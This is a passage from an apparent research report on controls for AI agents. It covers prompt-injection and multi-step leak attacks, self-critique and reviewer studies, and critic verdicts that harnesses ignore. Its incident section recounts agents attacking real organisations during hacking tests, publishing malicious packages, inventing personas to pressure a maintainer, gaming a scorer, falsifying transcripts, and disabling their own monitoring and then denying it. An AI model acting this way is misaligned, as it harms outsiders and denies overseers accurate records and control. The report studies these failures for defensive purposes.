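Suppose the accounts agent looks up all its suppliers' bank details, as it often has to, and then emails a summary to an auditor, which it is also permitted to do. If the auditor's address came from a fraudulent email, the agent has sent the company's supplier records to a stranger, even though the lookup and the email may both look normal. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to agents that use MCP, gives this combination of a database query and an email as an example, and notes that each tool can comply fully with policy on its own.

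*ChainWatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which sequences of individually innocuous calls achieved the attacker's goal more than 90 percent of the time against GPT-4.1. Its review of research on MCP security up to April 2026 found no published defence aimed at this kind of attack. Defences built for other purposes, such as CaMeL with its fixed plans, may help. The GAP benchmark's figures exclude this harm because its rules assess one call at a time. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of an agent that queries a patient list and a medication database separately, breaks no rule with either query, and then combines the results into information it should not have.

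One remedy is to give the filter the whole run instead of only the latest call. Chen and colleagues found that models' accuracy held up over long runs and improved in later steps, where there was more behaviour to judge. However, they had edited a recognisable fault into one step of each run, and a sequence attack may contain no such step. *ASEval*'s guard models also monitored the course of each run but missed most of the harmful runs.

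Private data can also leak through a single permitted action. Chen and colleagues tested privacy with cases in which the agent passes personal details, a secret key or internal data to a tool that plainly has no use for them. They chose obvious mismatches so that the correct answer would be clear. Mismatches are harder to spot in ordinary business. A remittance email to a supplier should contain that supplier's account number, but including another supplier's number instead is a privacy breach. The two emails differ by a few digits, and a filter that has only the text cannot determine whose number it is.

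In both cases, the missing fact is where a piece of data came from, which *Kairos* and PACE take into account. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' actions, distinguishes systems that log events from information-flow defences, which track how untrusted data spreads through a run. An information-flow defence could hold any message that would send supplier records to an address taken from an outside email, however ordinary the wording, but it would also delay sending records to a real auditor who writes from a new address.

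## Experiments on self-critique

Unlike most filters, a model that reviews its own work still has the user's request in its prompt. Developers first used self-critique to improve quality, with no attacker in mind. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, using a different prompt for each step. It repeats the commenting and rewriting until it meets a stopping condition. The examples include making a chat reply more engaging and a program faster.

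*Reflexion* (2023) applied self-critique to agents. After each attempt, the model turns a signal from its environment, such as a score or a failed test, into a short written note, which it reads before trying again. Over 12 attempts, this raised success on simulated household tasks by 22 percentage points. The paper also reported gains of 20 percent on questions that require reasoning and up to 11 percent on programming.

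In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model criticised and revised its own harmful answers according to written principles, and Anthropic then trained it on the revisions. This training can make a model less likely to propose a harmful action, but it does not check any particular action before the harness carries it out.

### When a second look makes answers worse

Some of the early gains depended on information that a real user would not have. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several experiments, including Reflexion's reasoning test, had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

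With that help, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems rose from 95.5 to 97.5 percent. Without it, the score fell to 91.5 percent after one round of self-correction and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-4 answered only 200 of these questions, so part of the drop could be chance. GPT-3.5's score on more than 1,200 multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems with its answer led it to choose a wrong option instead.

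Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one of Self-Refine's writing tests, the model received the full instructions only at the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions to the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

Another experiment tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0 percent on the mathematics problems. Taking the most common of nine separate answers scored 88.2 percent, so the criticism gave no improvement over a vote.

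*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction worked when the model received reliable external feedback, such as the result of running its code. It also worked after extensive training for the purpose, and on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where the model can split the answer into parts and check each separately. The review concluded that finding the error is a bigger obstacle than fixing it.

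### Newer models

These early results came from models that are now several generations old, and later models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven sets of tasks without outside feedback. Averaged over the models, self-correction improved the results on every set.

The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model has to find values that make a formula true. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66 percent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. On tests of general reasoning and expert knowledge, models changed up to 13.25 percent of their answers from right to wrong, and the strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. In a word game, Claude Haiku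 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns, which lowered its score.

Many recent models also reconsider their answers without a separate prompt, as part of the reasoning they write before replying. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined these reflections in eight models and found that most reflections just confirmed the first answer. Usually fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

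Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the reasoning of models with downloadable weights, and the models often corrected them. Both findings may be right, because a planted error can clash with the reasoning around it, whereas a model's own error usually follows from what it has already written.

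The most informative recent evidence on agents comes from programming. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests. The agents had to carry out each request on the code they had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agents did not see the results. On average, the agents completed 51 percent of the chains.

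The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. When four models wrote tests from the specification alone, only 30 to 56 percent of the test suites accepted a correct program written by a human. After an agent had submitted a faulty change without noticing, it failed the next request about twice as often. Part of that increase was because later requests were harder, but most of it remained when Cuadron and Gupta compared the same requests on working code.

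In another test, the agents were told after each failure only that verification had failed, and they had one chance to make a repair. Average completion rose from 51 to 59 percent. Restarting the agent without the message did not help, so the gain came from the information. More precise information helped more. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of being told only that verification had failed. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

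An accounts agent could receive similar help from software that tells it when an invoice's account number differs from the one on file.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge their own actions more leniently than the same actions from elsewhere. Ten models rated the correctness or risk of code changes, emails and other actions. In one condition, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the conversation or in the same reply as the rating.

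Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own output. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code. The effect was strongest when the rating model had actually produced the action. Some ratings reversed. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

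This leniency applied more to bad work than to good, so it made the ratings less useful. When the model rated code changes in a new conversation, a correct change outscored an incorrect one in 99 percent of comparisons. This fell to 89 percent when the model rated each change in the same reply that produced it.

Neither telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code nor giving it more room to reason made much difference. The bias seems to come from having the model's own output in the conversation, so a developer can largely avoid it by having the action reviewed in a new one. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the material again. A developer who tests a critic only on work it didn't produce may never notice the bias. The tasks in this study were short, and the size of the effect in a long agent run is unknown.

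Reviewing work in a new conversation may help little with some kinds of error. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that a Claude model had written. The same model's F1 score was 28.6 when it reviewed them in a new conversation and 27.1 in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. The new conversation also left out the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting afresh.

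Some leniency remains even when the reviewer has no record of writing the work. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review programs in new sessions, without telling them which model had written each one. The three GPT models favoured their own code whether or not it worked. They accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own wrong programs but only 37 to 52 percent of other models', and they rejected 14 to 34 percent of their own correct programs compared with 45 to 61 percent of other models'.

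This can happen even if a model does not recognise its own style, because a model that interprets an ambiguous request one way when writing a program will probably interpret it the same way when reviewing one. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, accepting 91 percent of its own wrong programs and 75 percent of other models'. Four of the ten reviewers showed no clear difference.

Tests of models as judges of conversation have had similarly mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured customer-service replies from their own model family, though GPT-5 did so the least. *DistressBench* (2026) found no material favouritism among three other judges of crisis support. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, gave high scores to its own replies, but it also gave high scores to every other model and ranked itself last of 25. Researchers who don't correct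 for a judge's overall leniency can therefore mistake it for favouritism.

### A different model as reviewer

If a model is a poor judge of its own work, another model might do better. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and the reviewer, which could not run the code, either approved it or rewrote it. The table gives the share of final programs that were correct.

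| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the stronger programmer, and its reviews greatly improved GPT-5.5's work. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program. Even the best score for reviewed GPT-5.5 programs was slightly below Claude's score without review, so a company with both models might do better to have Claude write the program.

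Song's experiment provides some evidence for combining different models. Two reviews by the author model found 42.7 percent of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by an outside model found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may again have come from ability rather than from combining models. A cheaper outside model was no better than the author model.

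Song's data also have problems. Song excluded one set of same-model reviews because 92 percent of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining same-model records cannot be fully checked because they contain no raw output from the model.

In Cuadron and Gupta's review test, hardly any pairing worked. The ten reviewers could write and run their own tests, but they averaged 53 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven accepted 77 to 95 percent of wrong programs, and the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of correct ones. The wrong programs were difficult cases because each had already got past the agent that wrote it, but those are the errors a second reviewer most needs to catch.

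Such results occur partly because models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. If that continues, stronger reviewers will find more errors but become less independent of the models they review.

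The benefit of choosing a reviewer from another developer is less certain. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Errors were not detectably more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families. Changing the model therefore gave some independence, but much less than the calculation for two independent checks assumes.

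### Warnings that the harness ignores

Even a critic that finds the problem cannot prevent an action if the harness ignores its warning. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five designs and software frameworks for agents: Reflexion, ReAct, Tree-of-Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. By default, all five treated a critic's verdict as advisory, so the harness recorded the warning and continued. Wang attributes this to the original purpose of self-critique, which was to improve an agent's answers and did not require the agent to stop.

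Wang then made the verdict binding, so that any warning ended the run, and left the critic unchanged. Attack success rates fell sharply.

| Test | Advisory verdict | Binding verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, all models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Main test, five closed models | 26.4–58.0% | 0–2.0% |
| Larger set of 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo tasks | 56.2% | 15.4% |
| AutoGen, simulated | 74% | 24% |
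| LangChain, simulated | 83% | 31% |

The binding verdict rarely interrupted harmless work. Each of the five closed models handled 50 harmless tasks, and the verdict wrongly stopped four of the 250, at most one per model. All four plans contained cautious wording, such as a reminder to check the user's permission. An office whose agents often write such reminders might have more false alarms.

Some attacks succeeded because the harness could not parse the critic's verdict. On the AgentDojo tasks, Grok-4's critiques were often so hedged that the harness found no clear warning and continued. Attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded 47.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for each of the other two models. A stricter harness would stop whenever it could not parse the verdict, as Codex does not run an action if its automatic review fails. That would be safer but would interrupt more legitimate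 work.

Wang instead trained a small language model to decide whether an ambiguous critique should stop the run. Attacks got past the trained model in 0.71 percent of cases, compared with 2.63 percent for the same model without the training and 15.0 percent for a keyword list, so most of the improvement came from using a language model to read the critique. However, these critiques were artificial, and for one type of ambiguity the trained model stopped every harmless task.

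The results for AutoGen and LangChain are less direct than the others because they come from simulations, which Wang wrote after reading the code of an early version of each. The simulations may not match current versions. The paper's statement that no deployed framework enforces a critic's verdict is also too broad if it includes finished products, since Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both block actions based on a model's verdict.

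### A formula for the value of enforcement

Wang argues mathematically that enforcement is important. If the critic flags an attack with probability p_d, and the harness stops the run after a flag with probability p_e, then according to Wang the attack success rate is at least 1 − p_d·p_e.

This bound counts every attack that the critic does not stop as a success, but attacks can also fail for other reasons, for example because the model never carries out the planted instruction. With no enforcement, p_e is 0 and the bound gives an attack success rate of 100 percent, whereas the measured rate was 48.3 percent.

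Wang attributes the difference to runs that stop on their own, which would make p_e small but not zero. This doesn't fit the figures, because with Wang's p_d of 0.71, the bound matches the success rate of 48.3 percent only if p_e is about 0.73 (1 − 0.71 × 0.73 ≈ 0.48). An enforcement rate that high also contradicts the paper's main finding that the harness ignores warnings.

The bound also fails when enforcement is complete (p_e = 1). It predicts an attack success rate of at least 29 percent, but the measured rate was 10.8 percent. Wang's table marks this as a confirmation, although a result below the predicted minimum disproves the bound. The bound fails partly because it was calculated for a single review, while a run with several gives the critic more chances to stop the attack.

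A more realistic estimate starts from s, the attack success rate with no check:

attack success rate ≈ s(1 − p_d·p_e)

Here p_d is the chance that the critic flags the attack at any point in the run. With Wang's figures and full enforcement, the estimated success rate is 0.483 × (1 − 0.71), or about 14 percent. The measured rate is 10.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 15 percent, which is consistent with the estimate. The formula assumes that the critic is equally good at flagging attacks that would have succeeded and those that would have failed. If it mostly catches clumsy attacks that would have failed, the true success rate will be higher than the estimate.

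The value of p_d is uncertain. Wang describes 0.71 as measured but does not explain how. According to counts elsewhere in the paper, the critic flagged about 87 percent of the attack-containing review rounds used to train the small model. Using 0.87 for p_d lowers the estimate to 0.483 × 0.13, or about 6 percent. The measured rate lies between the two estimates, so the formula works as a rough guide, but this experiment does not test it precisely.

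Wang's practical conclusion still holds under the corrected formula. If p_e is 0, the success rate stays at s however good the critic is. At Wang's value of s, each extra 10 percentage points of detection lowers the success rate by about 4.8 percentage points if p_e is 1. A developer with an advisory critic should therefore make its verdict binding before improving the critic. A model that is better at resisting attacks without help has a lower s, which reduces the success rate at every level of detection and enforcement.

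### How much access the attacker has

The large effect in Wang's main test depends on an attacker who can write directly into the agent's plan, but most outsiders can only plant text that the agent reads through a tool. When Wang's attacks came through tool outputs, they succeeded in 1.8 percent of runs with an advisory verdict and 0.9 percent with a binding one. With about 110 runs in each group, that is two successes versus one, a difference far too small to show any benefit from making the verdict binding.

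Attacks through tool outputs succeeded more often on the AgentDojo tasks, at 12.3 percent, so the risk is not always negligible. If a critic caught 71 percent of those attacks and the harness enforced its decisions, the formula would give a success rate of about 3.6 percent. That reduction would still be worthwhile, but much smaller in absolute terms than the fall from 48.3 to 10.8 percent.

The test also assumed that the attacker could restore the harmful step each time the model revised its plan. This kept an advisory critique from working as it normally does, by prompting a better plan, so the results probably understate how much it helps against a single malicious email. An attacker who can keep changing the plan may also be able to tamper with the check, particularly in agents like those Pirch and colleagues tested, where checks run with the same privileges as other code.

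A binding verdict would stop the accounts agent's 4,800-dollar payment if the model flagged the invoice. But p_d is close to zero for an invoice in which only the account number is false, so a binding verdict would almost never stop that payment.

### Choosing the critic

Models vary widely in how well they catch harmful steps. Wang tested ten open-weight models by measuring how often a harmful step passed the model's own review. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, let through 12 to 16 percent of harmful steps, depending on how the step was worded. R1-Llama, with 70 billion, let through 96 to 99 percent, which makes it almost useless as a critic even when its verdict is binding.

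Wang describes R1-Llama as both the strongest planner and the worst auditor of the ten models, but the paper gives no planning scores to support the first claim. The safer conclusion is that a larger model is not necessarily a better critic. Wang also suspects that training for reasoning makes models better at justifying a bad step, though this is based on very few models.

In a separate comparison with binding verdicts, attacks succeeded in 4.5 percent of runs when a model reviewed its own plan and in 10.3 percent when a model from another company did. Wang concludes that models from different companies share blind spots because their safety training is similar. The breakdown by model does not support this well, because under outside review attacks succeeded in 33.3 percent of the runs planned by GPT-5.5 and in none of those planned by the other two models.

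According to the paper's main text, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's plans. Claude Opus also let 14.8 percent of attacks through when it reviewed its own plans, while GPT-5.5 let none through when it reviewed either model's plans. A simpler explanation is that Claude Opus was the weaker critic on this task. In Xiang and colleagues' programming test of the same two models, Claude was much the better reviewer. A company cannot assume that a good code reviewer will also recognise a dangerous plan, so it needs to test critics on the kind of work its own agents do.

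The most successful method in Wang's comparison combined the model's own review with ordinary code. The code measured how far the agent's plan had moved from a clean version and stopped the run if the difference was too large. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.1 percent of the time. When the attacker could adapt and try several versions, the success rate rose to between 55 and 61 percent.

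## Incidents: which controls worked and how long discovery took

In the most serious incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026, agents broke into other organisations' systems while trying to complete tasks that their own developers had set. These incidents involved no attacker, unlike Wang's experiments, in which an attacker tampered with the agent's plan.

Many of these tasks were hacking tests, in which a model had to extract hidden data from a practice target. Developers usually run such tests without the cyber classifiers that block hacking in their public products, because they want to measure a model's full ability.

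The table lists the main cases in which an agent acted on outsiders. The last column shows how long the organisation running the agent took to discover what the agent had done.

| Case | Began in 2026 | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, while collecting old transcripts | About 7 months |
| Anthropic, three later cases | April (earliest) | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
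| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | July 11 | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Anthropic, tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, in its logs | 72 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 25 | The institute's network monitoring | 3 days |

In the two cases with the shortest delays, a security team noticed unusual activity on a live system. In the other four, a developer found the incident in stored records weeks or months later.

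### Test runs that reached the real internet

All four of Anthropic's evaluation incidents happened in hacking tests built by the same outside company. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment, with no second barrier.

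The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by luck. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

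Nobody stopped these runs while they were under way. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The victims did not raise the alarm either. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the first three cases, and neither had noticed anything.

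### What a model's stated beliefs are worth

Anthropic disclosed the first three cases on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour. Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, in which Claude repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

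Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to new copies of the same model. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The researchers also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped taking offensive actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

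Anthropic now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the model had been sincerely mistaken, but a model that explains away the evidence needs different training or a control that does not depend on its judgement.

Biased reasoning can also mislead a second model. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the three main incidents. One new monitor, which reads chains of thought after a run ends, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

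Anthropic also says that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But it built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new kind of case would be. A fair test would also count how often the monitors interrupt harmless runs.

### Searching the records afterwards

Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the January case, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

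The next search covered about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This search is better evidence than the first, mainly because it covered far more runs. Finding four known cases again is only a modest test, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Harm that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage. The reviewer was also a Claude model, which could share the blind spots of the models it reviewed.

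Still, people learned of these incidents only because the transcripts had been stored. Some organisations had noticed nothing, which fits Lampson's point that a leak generally leaves no sign. A search like Anthropic's can find such cases, but only if a company keeps its transcripts and chooses to look.

### The false homicide tip

On July 18, a Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model had invented the information. Its instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

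Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police website filtered out the message as spam before it reached detectives. This control worked, but it also meant that no detective read the tip and asked where it had come from.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after it was sent. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The harm was small, but the case shows why a company that wants an agent only to read web pages needs a permission rule that separates reading from submitting forms. Both actions may use the same browser tool and the same allowed address.

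### The Medicare portal

On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It used no account or password, so investigators had no stolen credential to trace. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or other personal information.

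Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

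The Australian government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but OpenAI chose to wait during the second. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its incident, although that case was much simpler.

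### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking hacking tests in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, and each was supposed to be isolated from the others. Both limits failed because the sandboxes shared an internal service, which the agents used to exchange messages and eventually reach the internet.

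OpenAI published a detailed timeline in August. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop.

The shared service failed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential from new workloads and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents reached the internet again on July 8.

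Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They first used Hugging Face users' access tokens that had been exposed on the internet, then obtained credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. None of these credentials were linked to OpenAI by name. OpenAI's internal records had a similar weakness because many research workloads shared one credential for the internal service.

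Hugging Face caught and contained the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement. It then announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had been responsible, but it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

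OpenAI made the connection only on July 20. An alert the day before had led its staff to investigate their own research systems, where they found evidence that agents had used an outside account for storage. The files in that account included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the agents by comparing evidence, which required OpenAI to find its own evidence and come forward.

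Discovery came nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the June 27 alert, and 55 days after the day in May when agents are known to have bypassed the network limits. The alert worked as intended, but staff were not required to act on it. The advisory verdicts in Wang's experiments had the same weakness, since the harness was not required to enforce them.

OpenAI says that one of its newer controls, monitoring of chains of thought, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also says that another, Codex's Auto-review, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested in preliminary experiments. Both results are plausible, but more alerts might not have prevented the breach, because staff had received a relevant one two weeks before it and let the test continue.

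Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task and joined anyway.

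OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick it into giving them a pass.

METR and OpenAI also seem to differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. A transcript could therefore show a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two statements may refer to different runs or different copies of the record. Either way, an investigator would need a second record that the agent cannot influence.

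The investigation was independent but limited. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important beyond what its report notes. Because there was so much material, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's own report or its handling of the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. METR also acknowledges that, when editing and negotiating redactions, it considered whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

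### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out their tasks. One of the agents later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had apparently taken routine instructions as permission, but OpenAI could not fully explain the behaviour.

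Both agents were doing routine coding work, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026). That makes these cases more relevant to ordinary companies than the hacking tests, even though nobody outside OpenAI was affected. The monitoring also failed to meet Anderson's requirement that no program be able to tamper with the monitor.

The denial is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did. An agent may give a false account without intending to deceive, for example if the relevant steps are no longer in its prompt. Either way, an investigator would need to check the accounts agent's answer to "Did you change the supplier's bank details?" against the records.

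### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, responded fastest among these cases. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had not told the agents to leave real people and organisations alone.

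Agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on people being alert.

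No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. But the sandbox could not protect outsiders, because the agents could reach them over a connection that AISI had allowed.

AISI's general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the tests, flagged unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not happened to use an anonymity network that the monitoring was set to detect. AISI concluded that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

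The credentials in this case belonged to accounts the agent had created under false names. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Each account would have looked to the maintainer like a separate person with no visible link to a government laboratory.

### How often this happens

Unusually, AISI reported how many runs were uneventful. Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21 percent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 44 runs with the other five models had any. These rates come from one difficult exercise in which some prompts wrongly suggested that there was no legitimate solution. The runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

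No comparable figure exists for agents in everyday use. Nobody has published a count of harmless runs under similar conditions, so the incidents show that a control can fail but not how often. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. Nobody knows how many other cases went undiscovered. A company that searches 481 million transcripts will probably find more incidents than a company that searches none, so a longer list does not prove that a company's agents are worse.

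Most of the serious cases also come from tests without the safeguards of public products. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this point about AISI's findings. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using Codex's normal harness and system prompt could cut the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task by more than 99 percent. This is a good reason to expect fewer such attacks from ordinary products, but it is weaker evidence about quieter failures, such as an agent submitting a form nobody wanted or changing a monitoring setting.

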